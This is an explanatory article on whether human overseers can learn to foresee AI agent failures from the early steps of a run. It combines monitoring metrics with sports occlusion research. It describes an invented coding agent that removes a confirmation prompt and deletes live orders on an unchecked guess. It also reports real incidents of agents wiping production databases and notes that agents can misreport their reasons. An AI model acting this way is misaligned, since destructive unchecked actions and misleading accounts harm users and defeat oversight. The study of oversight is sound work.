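# Whether people can learn to foresee an AI agent's failure from the first part of its run

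## What it means to foresee an agent's failure

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as commands, clicks or movements, rather than returning a single answer as a chatbot does. Agents repair software, search the web and move robot arms. The mistake that causes an agent to fail can come many steps before anyone sees damage. An overseer, meaning a person who watches the run and can stop or correct it, would do more good by recognising the trouble then. Sports scientists have long studied a similar skill by stopping a film early, for instance just before a player strikes the ball, and asking viewers what happens next. Whether the skill can exist for AI agents depends on what "foreseeing a failure" means in their case and how it would be measured.

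### An invented run

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks a coding agent to repair a sales report that counts some orders twice.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the project's files | A report script, a settings file, a folder of tests |
| 2 | Runs the report | A total that is plainly too high |
| 3 | Opens the settings, finds a database named "orders_copy" and reasons that it must be a test copy | The database's address |
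| 4 | Searches that database for repeated orders | 212 pairs with the same customer, date and amount |
| 5 | Writes a script that deletes one order from each pair | Confirmation that the file exists |
| 6 | Runs the script in preview mode | A list of 212 orders |
| 7 | Removes the script's "are you sure?" prompt | Confirmation of the edit |
| 8 | Runs the script | "212 rows deleted" |
| 9 | Runs the report again and notes that the bug is gone | A lower total |
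| 10 | Runs the project's tests | One failure: payments with no matching order |

The assumption at step 3 was wrong. "orders_copy" was the shop's live database, which had kept its odd name since a move between servers. Many of the 212 pairs came from customers who really had bought the same thing twice in a day. The double counting came from the report script, which the agent never examined.

A run's trajectory is the full record of the agent's stated reasoning, its actions and what it observed after each action. A prefix is the part of the trajectory up to a given step, so the prefix at step 5 is the first five rows of the table. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) write the prefix at step t as (q, c₁, …, c_t), where q is the task and each c pairs an action with the observation that followed. Anyone judging the run at step t may not use the later steps or the final verdict.

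An overseer who reads the prefix at step 5 and judges that the run will end badly is anticipating the failure. An overseer who sees "212 rows deleted" at step 8 and recognises the live database has detected the failure quickly, but too late to save the orders. Diagnosis means tracing the damage back afterwards to the unchecked guess at step 3. Huang and colleagues compare the recorded trajectory to an aircraft's black box, which helps investigators after a crash, and contrast it with a cockpit alarm, which sounds while the crew can still act.

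Usage varies slightly between fields. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls judging a completed run detection and judging it any earlier prediction. In *Proactive Fault Management* (Salfner, 2010), a set of lecture slides on keeping computer systems running, diagnosis follows prediction and precedes the remedy. It means searching for the fault behind a failure that hasn't happened yet. Work on AI agents mostly uses "diagnosis" for explaining a failure after it has happened.

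Diagnosis needs a rule for which step to blame. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the "decisive error", the earliest step at which a correct replacement would have let the agent go on to succeed. Step 3 qualifies, since an agent that had checked the address there could have left the orders alone. Taken literally, the rule is too broad, because an agent that started again from step 1 might also succeed by luck. To label runs that failed naturally, *AgentForesight* also requires its language-model judges to confirm that the step contains a real and substantial error.

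An early error doesn't determine the outcome, though. In another run, the agent might make the same guess at step 3, look up the server's address at step 6, see its mistake and repair the report script instead. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) treats a run as on a failure path only from the first critical error that goes uncorrected. That rule works for labelling finished runs, but the overseer at step 3 cannot apply it, because any correction would come later. The overseer has only a cue, which is something visible early that makes one outcome more likely than another.

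Lead time is the number of steps or seconds between a warning and the failure it concerns. In the invented run, a warning at step 5 comes three steps before the deletion and five before the failed test, but only the three steps before the deletion matter to the shop. A warning at step 9 would come after the orders were gone, yet a scoring scheme based only on how runs end would count it as foresight because it came one step before the final verdict. Cerveira, Domingos and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring lead times for failure prediction*, measure from the fault itself, which in the invented run gives five steps from the wrong assumption to the deletion. That is roughly the longest lead time a warning about this mistake could have. They point out that the interval has to be long enough both to make the prediction and to act on it.

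A forecast also needs a horizon. Huang and colleagues ask for the probability that a run will end in failure within the next H steps. The invented run ends in failure at step 10, so if H is three, the right answer is no at step 5 and yes at step 7. With no limit on H, the right answer is yes throughout.

### Why the warning has to come during the run

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that checking an agent's work only after it finishes is not enough, because agents can take actions with harmful or irreversible consequences and a review of outputs alone misses errors. They also argue that testing before release cannot cover everything, because developers build agents to choose their own steps and so cannot list every sequence in advance.

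A real case from April 2026 resembles the invented one. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with a machine-written summary in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, reports that a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, causing a 30-hour outage. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the agent's explanation that it had guessed its command would affect only staging, the test version of the system, and had not checked. The hosting company told Live Science that it had restored the data (*'I violated every principle I was given'*). The deletion took nine seconds, which left an overseer almost no time to notice it, let alone stop it, so a useful warning would have had to come while the agent was still guessing. The agent's explanation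 is weak evidence about the cause, because agents can give misleading accounts of what drove their actions, as Mitchell and colleagues note.

Fortune (2025) described an earlier case in which an agent from the software company Replit reportedly wiped a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change running systems.

### How to score a forecast

Suppose an overseer reads the prefixes of many recorded runs and gives a warning for each run they expect to fail. The runs need to be recorded because if a warning stops a live run, no one can see how it would have ended. A warning is a hit if the run failed and a false alarm if it succeeded. The sister run above would produce a false alarm if the overseer objected at step 3. The hit rate H is the share of failed runs that drew a warning, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of successful runs that did.

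Neither rate means much alone, since an overseer who warns about every run scores 100% on both. The share of correct answers can also mislead. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on signal detection theory gives a hypothetical example of two people taking a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones, while the other has 98% hits and 50% false alarms. The first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, but according to the theory their memories are equally good and the second person is just more willing to say yes.

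Signal detection theory reaches that verdict by separating two things. Carried over to agents, it supposes that each prefix leaves the overseer with some amount of suspicion, higher on average for runs that will fail, but variable from run to run. The overseer warns whenever suspicion passes a threshold, the criterion. Lowering the criterion raises hits and false alarms together. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion for failing runs and the average for successful ones, in standard deviations. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formula

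d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Both people in the memory test come out at a d′ of about 2. A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot tell the two kinds of case apart.

Many monitors, and some human judges, give a risk score instead of a yes or no. Their hit rate can then be plotted against their false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under the resulting curve is called the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

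The area under the curve is the chance that a judge gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen failed run than to a randomly chosen successful one. For example, a judge might score three failed runs at 80, 60 and 30, and three successful runs at 50, 40 and 20. These runs form nine pairs of one failure and one success. The failed runs at 80 and 60 outrank all three successes, and the one at 30 outranks only the success at 20, so the judge ranks seven of the nine pairs correctly, or 78%. Measuring the area directly gives the same figure. As the threshold falls, it first passes the failed runs at 80 and 60, which raises the hit rate to 2/3 with no false alarms. It then passes the successes at 50 and 40, each of which adds a strip 1/3 wide and 2/3 high. The failed run at 30 raises the hit rate to 1, so the success at 20 adds a strip 1/3 wide and 1 high. The total area is 2/9 + 2/9 + 3/9 =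 7/9.

This holds for any set of scores. Each successful run adds one strip to the area, and the strip's height is the share of failed runs that outrank that run. The total area is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen failed run outranks a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counted as half. Psychologists call the side-by-side task a two-alternative forced choice. The judge doesn't have to set a criterion for when to warn, so their general readiness to warn doesn't affect the result.

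The two measures convert into each other if suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for failing and successful runs. Set that spread to 1, and let the averages lie d′ apart. The difference in suspicion between a random failed run and a random successful one then has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, because the two variances add. The judge chooses correctly whenever the difference is above zero, which happens with probability

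AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given point. Read backwards, d′ = √2 · z(AUROC). For an AUROC of 0.55, z is 0.126 and d′ about 0.18. For 0.84, z is 0.994 and d′ about 1.4.

If an overseer wrongly interrupted one successful run in ten, a d′ of 0.18 would let them catch about 13 of every 100 failures, barely more than the 10 they would catch by warning at random. With a d′ of 1.4, they would catch about 55. Unlike the AUROC, these figures depend on the assumption of equal spread, which Stanislaw and Todorov regard as particularly doubtful in some yes/no tasks.

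An AUROC also depends on which runs are paired. If most failures come from hard tasks and most successes from easy ones, a judge can score well by recognising hard tasks. To avoid this, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses a within-task AUROC, which compares only runs of the same task by the same agent.

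Real oversight is more complicated because the overseer judges the same run repeatedly. The monitor that Zhang and colleagues describe outputs "continue" or "alarm" at every step. If a judge has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of ten steps, and the steps are independent, about 40% of successful runs will draw at least one. Huang and colleagues calculate their false-alarm rate per run, so a successful run with any alert counts as a false alarm. Waiting lets the judge see more of the run but leaves less lead time. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) makes this trade-off explicit by letting the user set the balance between accuracy and earliness.

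### The argument in five premises

The case for training overseers to foresee failures needs all of the following to be true.

1. Early steps carry a warning. Something in the prefix has to differ between runs that fail and runs of the same task that succeed. If the agent makes the same guess at step 3 in both, the guess cannot tell them apart.
2. People can perceive the warning. A statistical model might find a pattern across thousands of trajectories that no reader would notice in one, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the material an overseer faces as dense, lengthy and rapidly generated.
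3. Training improves this. Practice has to raise d′. A course that only made overseers readier to warn would produce more hits and more false alarms, and could easily look like a success.
4. The skill transfers to other agents. An overseer who has learned the habits of one agent may know little about those of its replacement.
5. Acting on the warning helps. Salfner cautions that frequent wrong predictions can leave a computer system less available, and an overseer who keeps halting sound runs could do similar harm.

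Some weaker conclusions would still hold if a premise turned out to be false. If the skill doesn't transfer between agents, a company that uses the same agent for a long time could still train its staff on that one. If training doesn't help but some people already foresee failure well from the early steps, employers could look for those people. But if the early steps contain no warning, neither talent nor practice would help, and the shop owner would do better to keep the agent away from the live database.

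## How cutting a film short shows what experts see early

A tennis player who waits until the ball's path is clear may not have time to return a fast serve. The player can move sooner and still do better than a guess only if the server's movements differ between a serve to the left and a serve to the right, and the player can read the difference. These conditions are the first two of the five premises, applied to a serve instead of an agent's run. Sports scientists test them together by cutting films short, a method they call temporal occlusion.

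In a typical experiment, researchers film many serves from the receiver's position and pick equal numbers to each side. They make several copies of each film and stop each copy at a different moment, for instance 160 milliseconds (ms) before the racket meets the ball, at contact, or just after. Viewers watch the copies in random order and say which way each ball will go. Nobody tells them whether they were right. The researchers then plot the share of correct answers against the cut-off time.

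Each shortened film is a prefix, like the first few rows of an agent's trajectory. The serves are split evenly between left and right, so a viewer who always answers "left" scores 50%, the same as guessing at random. Viewers see the same serves at every cut-off, because an early cut-off might otherwise look hard only because it had harder serves.

### Reading the results

Suppose that 12 experts and 12 novices each judged 32 serves at every cut-off, with these invented results:

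| Film stops | Experts correct | Novices correct |
|---|---|---|
| 240 ms before contact | 51% | 50% |
| 160 ms before contact | 52% | 49% |
| 80 ms before contact | 66% | 51% |
| At contact | 75% | 63% |
| 80 ms after contact | 92% | 88% |

A viewer who guesses on 32 serves will typically score about 9 percentage points above or below 50%, because the standard deviation is √(0.5 × 0.5/32) = 0.088. For the average of 12 such viewers, the standard deviation is about 2.5 points. Guessing could easily produce all the results in the first two rows, but not the experts' 66%.

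Between 160 and 80 ms before contact, the experts gained 14 points. They had seen only 80 ms more film, so that stretch must contain something that separates the two kinds of serve. The novices saw it too but hardly improved, so they couldn't use that information. Both groups improved in the last 80 ms before contact, and after contact the flight of the ball made the task easy for everyone.

The gap between the groups at a single cut-off doesn't show when it arose. The experts are 12 points ahead at contact, but they gained that lead in the window before the final 80 ms. Over the final 80 ms, the novices improved more (12 points against 9). Researchers therefore compare neighbouring cut-offs within each group. Weissensteiner, Abernethy and colleagues (2008), in *The Development of Anticipation*, credit a group with picking up information in a window only if its accuracy rises across the window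 and ends above the guessing level. Without the second condition, a group would get credit for recovering to 50% after a misleading movement had lowered its score to 42%.

### The founding experiments

*Anticipation Skill in a Real-World Task* (Williams, Ward and colleagues, 2002) describes one of the earliest of these experiments, which C. M. Jones and T. R. Miles ran in 1978. Expert, intermediate and novice tennis players watched films of serves that stopped 42 ms before impact, 126 ms after it or 336 ms after it. They then marked on a plan of the service court where they thought the ball would land. The experts beat the novices only when the film stopped early, and at 42 ms before impact they did better than chance and better than both other groups. If the experts had merely been keener, or more used to watching tennis, they should have led at every cut-off. However, the later films may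 have been too easy to show a difference between the groups.

Jones and Miles stopped their film at only one point before impact, so they could not tell when the useful information first appeared. Bruce Abernethy and D. G. Russell used two such points in a 1987 badminton experiment, in which 20 elite players and 35 novices predicted where a shuttle would land. *Pickup of Essential Kinematics Underpins Expert Perception of Movement Patterns* (Abernethy and Zawi, 2007) reports that the films stopped 167 ms before contact, 83 ms before, at contact, 83 ms after, or once the shuttle had finished its outward flight. The experts' predictions improved significantly over each of the first three intervals between these points. The novices' predictions did not improve between 167 and 83 ms before contact, but did over the next two intervals. The experts had therefore begun to use the opponent's movement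 at least one interval earlier. The arm holding the racket moved furthest during that earlier interval, and the racket itself moved furthest in the last 83 ms before contact, which gave the researchers a first hint about what each group was watching.

In cricket, Müller, Abernethy and Farrow (2006), in *How do world-class cricket batsmen anticipate a bowler's intention?*, showed films of two accomplished bowlers to expert, intermediate and novice batsmen. They stopped the films when the bowler's back foot landed, when the front foot landed, when the bowler released the ball, or after the ball bounced. Against the faster bowler, a swing bowler who makes the ball curve in the air, the experts used the bowler's movements between the front foot's landing and the release. Against the slow spin bowler, they could already use movements between the two landings, while the less skilled players depended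 entirely on the ball's flight. Highly skilled batsmen also used all the cues that weaker players used, plus early ones from the bowling hand and arm.

The cricket task also shows why the guessing level must be worked out separately for each measure. For the swing bowler, batsmen chose between three equally common deliveries: one that curves away from the batsman, one that curves in, and a short one that bounces early. The researchers scored length and curve separately. Because both curving deliveries are full-length, a batsman who called every ball full-length would be right about length two times in three, while guessing the curve of a full-length ball would be right half the time. A score of 60% would therefore be above the guessing level for curve but below it for length.

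Weissensteiner and colleagues later showed the swing-bowling films to 102 batsmen of different ages. Only the skilled adults and skilled under-20s could use the bowler's movements before release. Skilled under-15s could not, and neither could the less skilled adults, who had played for about as many years as the skilled adults. *Discrimination of visual anticipation in skilled cricket batsmen* (2016) compared 13 highly skilled batsmen with 17 elite club players and nine elite youth players. Only the highly skilled group beat chance when the film stopped at release. In *The progressive use of visual cues in skilled adolescent cricket batters*, 30 skilled adolescents needed to see 100 to 200 ms of ball flight to beat chance. The adolescent results don't agree perfectly, but together the studies suggest that people can play a sport well for years without learning to read its earliest cues.

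### Hiding part of the picture

Cutting a film short shows when useful information appears, but an opponent's arm, racket and trunk may all be moving at that moment. To find out which part matters, researchers hide one part of the picture and test whether viewers' judgement depends on it, a method called spatial occlusion.

Experts can be wrong about which cues they use, so asking them is quicker than cutting films short but less reliable. Müller, Dekker and colleagues (2022), in *Attributes of Expert Anticipation Should Inform the Design of Virtual Reality Simulators*, note that the badminton experts in the 1987 work said they used the moment when racket met shuttle, while the occlusion results suggested they used the arm that held the racket. Eye tracking doesn't settle the question either, because a player can see the arm in peripheral vision, or look at the racket without learning anything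 from it. Over 70% of the badminton players' fixations fell on the region around the racket, and experts and novices did not differ significantly in where they looked, for how long or in what order. Williams and colleagues did find a difference among 16 tennis players: the eight skilled players spent more time looking at the head, shoulders, trunk and hips, and the eight less skilled players spent more time looking at the racket.

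Abernethy and Russell stopped all their masked films at contact and covered a chosen area throughout the stroke:

| Area hidden | Experts' predictions | Novices' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Racket | Worse | Worse |
| Racket and the arm holding it | Worse still | No worse than with only the racket hidden |
| Head | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Lower body | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Hiding the head did not make viewers' predictions worse, so a mask in the picture was not enough to distract them. Hiding the arm removed information that the experts had been using and the novices had not. This fits the timing results, in which only the experts' predictions improved while the arm was moving furthest.

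An unchanged score proves less than it seems to. If the racket and the legs both give away the direction, a viewer who loses sight of the legs can still read the racket. As Abernethy and Zawi point out, masking shows whether a part provides information that viewers cannot get elsewhere in the picture. Finding out whether the part is informative at all requires the opposite experiment, in which viewers see that part alone. For a body part X, the two experiments measure different quantities:

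masking effect = accuracy with everything visible − accuracy with X hidden

isolation effect = accuracy with only X visible − guessing level.

Masking a cue can have a large effect even when showing it in isolation has none, and the reverse is also possible. At one extreme, only the angle between the arm and the racket reveals the shot's direction, so viewers have to guess if either is hidden, and seeing either one alone doesn't help. At the other extreme, the arm and the racket each reveal the direction fully, so hiding one changes nothing, but seeing either one alone is enough.

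Abernethy and Zawi carried out the isolation experiment with the strokes from 1987. They first reduced each film to 26 moving dots that marked the player's joints and other landmarks, the racket and the shuttle. The 12 experts were members of Malaysia's national training squad who had all been highly ranked in the world, and the 12 non-experts were students who played for fun. Both groups judged whether a stroke would go across the court or down the line. With both the dots and the ordinary film, the experts did better than the students when the picture stopped 83 ms before contact or at contact, and they beat chance at every cut-off. The experts could therefore predict the stroke's direction from movement alone, without colour, clothing or facial expression. Abernethy and Zawi acknowledge a conflicting result from Shim, Carlton and colleagues, who in 2005 found an expert advantage with live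 players and video but none with dots.

When the players then saw only some of the dots, the experts could use the racket alone in the last 83 ms before contact and the lower body alone more than 167 ms before contact. The students could use neither in those periods and needed to see connected parts of the body together. Hiding the legs had made no difference in 1987, so a mask that has no effect doesn't show that experts can't use the hidden part.

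Hiding the arm had hurt the earlier experts, but these stronger players got little from seeing the arm alone. This may be because an arm's position is more informative when viewers can compare it with the rest of the body. Abernethy and Zawi suggest other possible reasons, including the higher standard of their experts and the loss of shape and texture when a film is reduced to dots.

Another drawback of masks is that they change the picture as well as removing information. Huys, Cañal-Bruland and colleagues (2009), in *Global information pickup underpins anticipation of tennis shot direction*, compared masking with a method that disturbed the overall pattern of motion less. They left the whole tennis player visible but made one part of the player move the same way whatever the shot's direction. Accuracy fell under both methods when viewers lost the information from the arm and racket, but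 the researchers concluded that viewers rely on motion across the body rather than on one region.

Studies of other sports also support that view, although some parts of the body matter more than others. In *Anticipation in Baseball* (2022), 15 skilled players and 15 novices judged fastballs and curveballs from films that left out parts of the pitcher or showed them separately. The skilled players used the throwing arm and the ball together with the rest of the upper body. *Visual search strategy, selective attention, and expertise in soccer* (Williams and Davids, 1998) tested 12 experienced and 12 less experienced footballers on filmed three-on-three attacks. Hiding areas away from the ball and the passer hurt the experienced players' performance more, which suggests that they had been watching the rest of the attack develop.

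The useful part can also change during a movement. Causer, Smeeton and Williams (2017), in *Expertise differences in anticipatory judgements during a temporally and spatially occluded task*, found that skilled footballers could judge the direction of a penalty kick very accurately from film that stopped 80 ms before the kicker touched the ball. Earlier work had linked the angle of the kicker's hips between 150 and 50 ms before contact to the ball's direction. Causer and colleagues argue that good judgement depends on accumulating such cues over the whole action. Jalali, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Information Accrual From the Period Preceding Racket-Ball Contact for Tennis Ground Strokes*, avoided choosing likely body parts in advance by removing random pieces of the picture on every trial, a technique known as "bubbles".

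### More information or more time to look

A film that stops later shows more of the serve, but it also gives viewers more time. They might predict better because they can use that time to think, settle their eyes or make sense of what they saw earlier. If so, a rise in accuracy from one cut-off to the next would not show that useful information appeared between them.

In *Probing Expert Anticipation With the Temporal Occlusion Paradigm*, Farrow, Abernethy and Jackson (2005) used a moving window to separate the effect of seeing later information from the effect of having more time to look. In the usual progressive version, their tennis films ran from the server's preparation until 900, 600 or 300 ms before contact, until contact, or until 300 ms after it. In the moving-window version, viewers saw the server get ready, then a blank, then a 300 ms slice that ended at one of those points other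 than the first. All the slices were the same length, so a later slice offered different information but no more viewing time.

Eleven skilled players, from the professional circuit or the Australian Institute of Sport, and 16 novices each judged 144 clips of two servers. Averaged over both groups and both versions, accuracy was 58% at 600 ms before contact, 57% at 300 ms before, 74% at contact and 98% at 300 ms after. Accuracy rose at the same points in both versions, and the pattern over time did not differ significantly between them. Viewers did about five points worse overall with the moving window, which Farrow and colleagues attributed mainly to the interruption.

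These percentages can be converted to d′ and AUROC, the scales used for forecasts about agents. A viewer who favours neither side answers correctly with probability Φ(d′/2), because they in effect set their criterion halfway between two averages that are d′ apart. On that assumption, 57% correct corresponds to a d′ of about 0.4 and an AUROC of 0.60, and the 74% at contact to a d′ of about 1.3 and an AUROC of 0.82.

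The lack of a significant difference between the versions doesn't prove that viewing time never matters, particularly with only 27 viewers. At 600 ms before contact, accuracy was 63% in the progressive version and, judging from the overall average of 58%, roughly 53% in the moving-window version. That difference may be due to chance, or the moving-window slice may have been harder to interpret without the preceding movements. The evidence is stronger for the last 300 ms before contact, where accuracy clearly improved in both versions.

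*The influence of processing time on expert anticipation* (Baker, Farrow and colleagues, 2009) repeated the comparison in field hockey. Expert and novice goalkeepers predicted the direction of a drag flick, a shot in which the attacker sweeps the ball along with the stick and slings it at the goal. The goalkeepers picked up information at similar points in the action with both versions, so the result does not seem limited to tennis.

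Farrow and colleagues did not find a significant gap between skilled players, who averaged 74%, and novices, who averaged 70% (p = 0.06). Over the last 300 ms before contact, skilled players gained 19 points and novices 14, a difference in the expected direction. One of the two servers was easier to read than the other for both groups. The researchers suspected that cut-offs 300 ms apart were too coarse to reveal an advantage that may arise within a shorter period. Recent work often places cut-offs closer together. For example, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) stopped badminton films at 40 ms intervals in *Effects of progressive temporal-occlusion training on early anticipation of forehand drop-shot direction*.

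### How large the expert advantage is

*A comparison of perceptual anticipation in combat sports between experts and non-experts* (Zhang, Piras and colleagues, 2022) pooled experiments from fencing, karate, taekwondo, boxing, judo and sanda, a Chinese form of kickboxing. Experts gave the correct response 83.3% of the time and non-experts 68.5%. Across the 17 studies that measured accuracy, experts were more accurate by 1.24 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.68). If scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a randomly chosen expert would outscore a randomly chosen non-expert about 81% of the time. Experts also reacted faster, by about one standard deviation.

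The exact size of the expert advantage is uncertain. The abstract gives 1.51 for accuracy and a total of 27 studies, while the results section gives 1.24 and 42. Both estimates are large, but the studies behind them differ greatly. In fencing the accuracy advantage was only 0.14, not statistically distinguishable from zero, while in karate it was 3.08. The main analysis used only the highest and lowest skill levels from studies that tested three or more, which widens the gap. The pooled tests also went beyond occlusion to include reactions to photographs and live opponents. The figures therefore support a substantial expert advantage in responding to an opponent, but they don't show how much of it comes from reading the earliest cues.

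### Whether a screen test resembles play

A player in a match has to hit the ball as well as predict where it will go. Critics of the early experiments objected that small television screens and simple responses might deprive experts of information they normally use and so hide part of their advantage. Williams and colleagues therefore used near life-size films and had players step onto one of four pads while swinging a racket. The skilled players started moving about 140 ms earlier than the less skilled ones and were about equally accurate.

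Farrow and colleagues ran the test on a tennis court. Players tried to return real serves while wearing goggles whose lenses turned opaque within 3 ms and earmuffs that kept them from hearing the ball. The researchers recorded which way each player moved. An experimenter triggered the goggles by hand, so the timing varied, and only nine of the 15 skilled players and seven of the 14 novices had enough usable trials for the main analysis.

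Accuracy on court was lower than on screen, at 48% when vision ended 300 ms before contact, 58% at contact and 90% after it. The skilled players improved during the last 300 ms before contact, as they had in the laboratory, while the novices did no better than chance until they saw the ball in flight. The overall gap between the groups was again not statistically significant, so the court test supports the laboratory finding about when information becomes useful more strongly than it supports any estimate of the experts' advantage.

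Cricket provides evidence from more demanding play. In *An in-situ examination of the timing of information pick-up for interception*, Müller, Abernethy and colleagues had six highly skilled and six low-skilled batsmen face three real fast bowlers while wearing spectacles that blocked their vision at chosen points. The highly skilled batsmen were better at recognising a short ball from what they saw before its release. They also made better use of the ball's flight and hit it more often. Six players per group are too few to measure the advantage precisely, but the study shows experts using early information while trying to hit a ball.

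Researchers still disagree about whether people anticipate better when they respond with a real movement. Müller, Dekker and colleagues review studies that found an advantage for movement over speech and others that found none. They conclude that spoken answers, button presses and movements are all suitable for testing anticipation. Zhang, Piras and colleagues report that experts' advantage in accuracy grows as the test becomes more realistic, from 0.57 standard deviations with still pictures to 1.42 with video and 7.71 with live opponents. The last figure comes from a single study and is too extreme to rely on heavily. The figures for still pictures and video come from nine studies each.

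This objection has less force for overseers of AI agents, because reading a record on a screen and pressing a button to stop the run is close to their actual job. By contrast, a tennis player who circles "left" on an answer sheet uses little of the skill needed in a match.

Experts may also rely less on early cues in a match than in a test, because in a match they can wait for later ones. Professional players interviewed for *Returning Serve in Tennis* treated the ball toss as their main cue from the server's body, but ball flight overrode it once the racket had struck. Vernon, in *Decision making in tennis*, also found that ball flight influenced expert returners' actions most. An occlusion test removes that later information, so it measures what experts can do without it, which may be more than they choose to do in a match. An overseer who can recognize an early warning might likewise wait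 for the agent's next step to confirm it, but in a run like the shop's, that step could be the deletion.

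## Telling a real cue from known odds and from a misleading sign

Researchers' films show equal numbers of serves to the left and right, but real opponents have habits. If a server aims left 70% of the time, a receiver who always moves left will be correct 70% of the time without watching the serve. Similarly, if an agent fails a certain task in nine runs out of ten, an overseer who always predicts failure will usually be correct without watching the run.

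The 70% and the nine in ten are base rates. A base rate is the probability of an outcome before anything is known about the present case, and for agents it depends heavily on task difficulty. A cue comes from the case itself. A good forecast uses both, and Bayes' rule is the correct way to combine them.

### Combining a base rate with a cue

Let F stand for a run that fails, S for one that succeeds and c for a cue. The rule in its odds form is

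P(F | c) / P(S | c) = [P(F) / P(S)] × [P(c | F) / P(c | S)],

where P(F | c) means the probability of failure given the cue. The left side is the odds of failure once the overseer has seen the cue. The first bracket is the odds beforehand. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the cue is in failing runs than in successful ones. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability: P(F | c) equals P(F) × P(c | F) / P(c), the same holds for S, and dividing one by the other cancels P(c).

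Suppose an agent fails 20% of its runs, and a cue is three times as common in failures as in successes. Before the cue appears, the odds of failure are 1 to 4. Seeing the cue triples them to 3 to 4, which is a probability of about 43%.

Counting runs gives the same answer. Of 100 runs, 20 fail and 80 succeed. If the cue appears in 60% of the failures and 20% of the successes, it appears in 12 failing runs and 16 successful ones, so 43% of the 28 runs with the cue fail. Seeing the cue raises the estimated risk of failure from 20% to 43%, but an overseer who stopped every run with the cue would still interrupt more successful runs than failing ones. Of the 72 runs without the cue, eight fail, so its absence lowers the estimated risk to 11%.

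Not seeing the cue is less reassuring when the cue is rare. If it appeared in only 6% of failures and 2% of successes, seeing it would still raise the risk of failure from 20% to 43%, but not seeing it would lower the risk only to 19%.

A second cue with the same ratio would raise the odds to 9 to 4, or 69%, if it were independent of the first among failing runs and among successful runs. If the shop's agent had repeated its guess about "orders_copy" at step 5, that would have added little evidence, and an overseer who counted it as a new cue would have become too sure.

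A within-task AUROC measures only what a judge gets from cues, because the runs it compares share a base rate.

### When an opponent's habits help

Gredin, Bishop and colleagues (2018), in *Experts Integrate Explicit Contextual Priors and Environmental Information to Improve Anticipation Efficiency*, gave footballers a base rate and measured how they used it. Sixteen experts and 15 novices watched life-like films of two attackers running at them, one with the ball and one closely marked. In 67% of the films, the attacker with the ball dribbled away from his teammate; in the rest, he passed to him. Each film ran for about five seconds and stopped 120 ms after the dribble or pass began. Players pressed a button for left or right. They judged the same 48 films twice, once after the researchers had told them the percentages and once without being told.

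| Correct answers | Experts without the odds | Experts with the odds | Novices without the odds | Novices with the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When he dribbled | 66% | 72% | 61% | 70% |
| When he passed | 31% | 28% | 23% | 18% |
| All films | 54% | 57% | 48% | 53% |

Both groups gained when the attacker followed his habit and lost a little when he didn't. Their overall scores rose because he followed it twice as often as he broke it. The scores are low partly because any answer given after the film stopped was marked wrong. Even so, a player who always answered "dribble" before the film stopped would have scored 67%, ten points more than the experts scored with both the odds and the film.

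The players also pressed a second button during each film to show which answer they were leaning towards. Knowing the odds made the experts' early leanings more accurate before dribbles (45% correct, up from 26%) and less accurate before passes (57%, down from 71%). Their final answers before passes got only slightly worse, which suggests that they started from the odds and then corrected themselves as they watched. Gredin and colleagues conclude that misleading odds harmed the novices' final judgements but not the experts'. The evidence for that difference is weak, because final accuracy before passes fell by five points in one group and three in the other, and the 90% confidence interval for the harm to novices, on a measure that combines speed and accuracy, includes zero.

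A base rate should matter most when the cues are weak. If an attacker's habit makes the odds 2 to 1 in favour of a dribble, they stay there while the film shows nothing useful. If he then shifts his hips in a way that is ten times as common before a pass as before a dribble, the odds become 5 to 1 in favour of a pass, and his habit hardly matters.

Gredin, Bishop and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating explicit contextual priors and kinematic information during anticipation*, tested this by stopping similar films either halfway through or just before the final action. They told 15 skilled women footballers that the attacker dribbled 60% or 80% of the time. This information influenced the players' answers more when the film stopped early. When it stopped late, only the 80% figure still had an effect. The paper also describes a similar finding from forensic science, where background stories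 about a crime made people more likely to declare two fingerprints a match, but only when the prints were unclear.

Goalkeepers show a similar pattern. In *The Temporal Dynamics of the Effect of a Priori Information*, Ji and Zhou (2023) had 20 goalkeepers and 24 students predict the direction of filmed penalty kicks before and after training. Half of each group trained on kickers who strongly preferred one direction, and half on kickers with no preference. Learning the preference improved the goalkeepers' predictions only when the film stopped at the earliest point, 100 ms before the foot met the ball. The students relied on the preference however much of the kick they saw, and did worse when the kicker's movement contradicted it.

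### When the habit stops

Skilled players can still do badly when an opponent changes. Mann, Schaefers and Cañal-Bruland (2014), in *Action preferences and the anticipation of action outcomes*, tested 20 handball goalkeepers from the top three Dutch women's divisions. The goalkeepers watched penalty throws, cut off 80 ms before the ball left the hand, and predicted which of four corners the ball would go to. Before training, they were right 51% to 59% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. Ten of them then trained on 72 throws by two players who each sent 75% to the top-left corner, and saw where every throw went. The other ten watched the same players throw equally to all corners.

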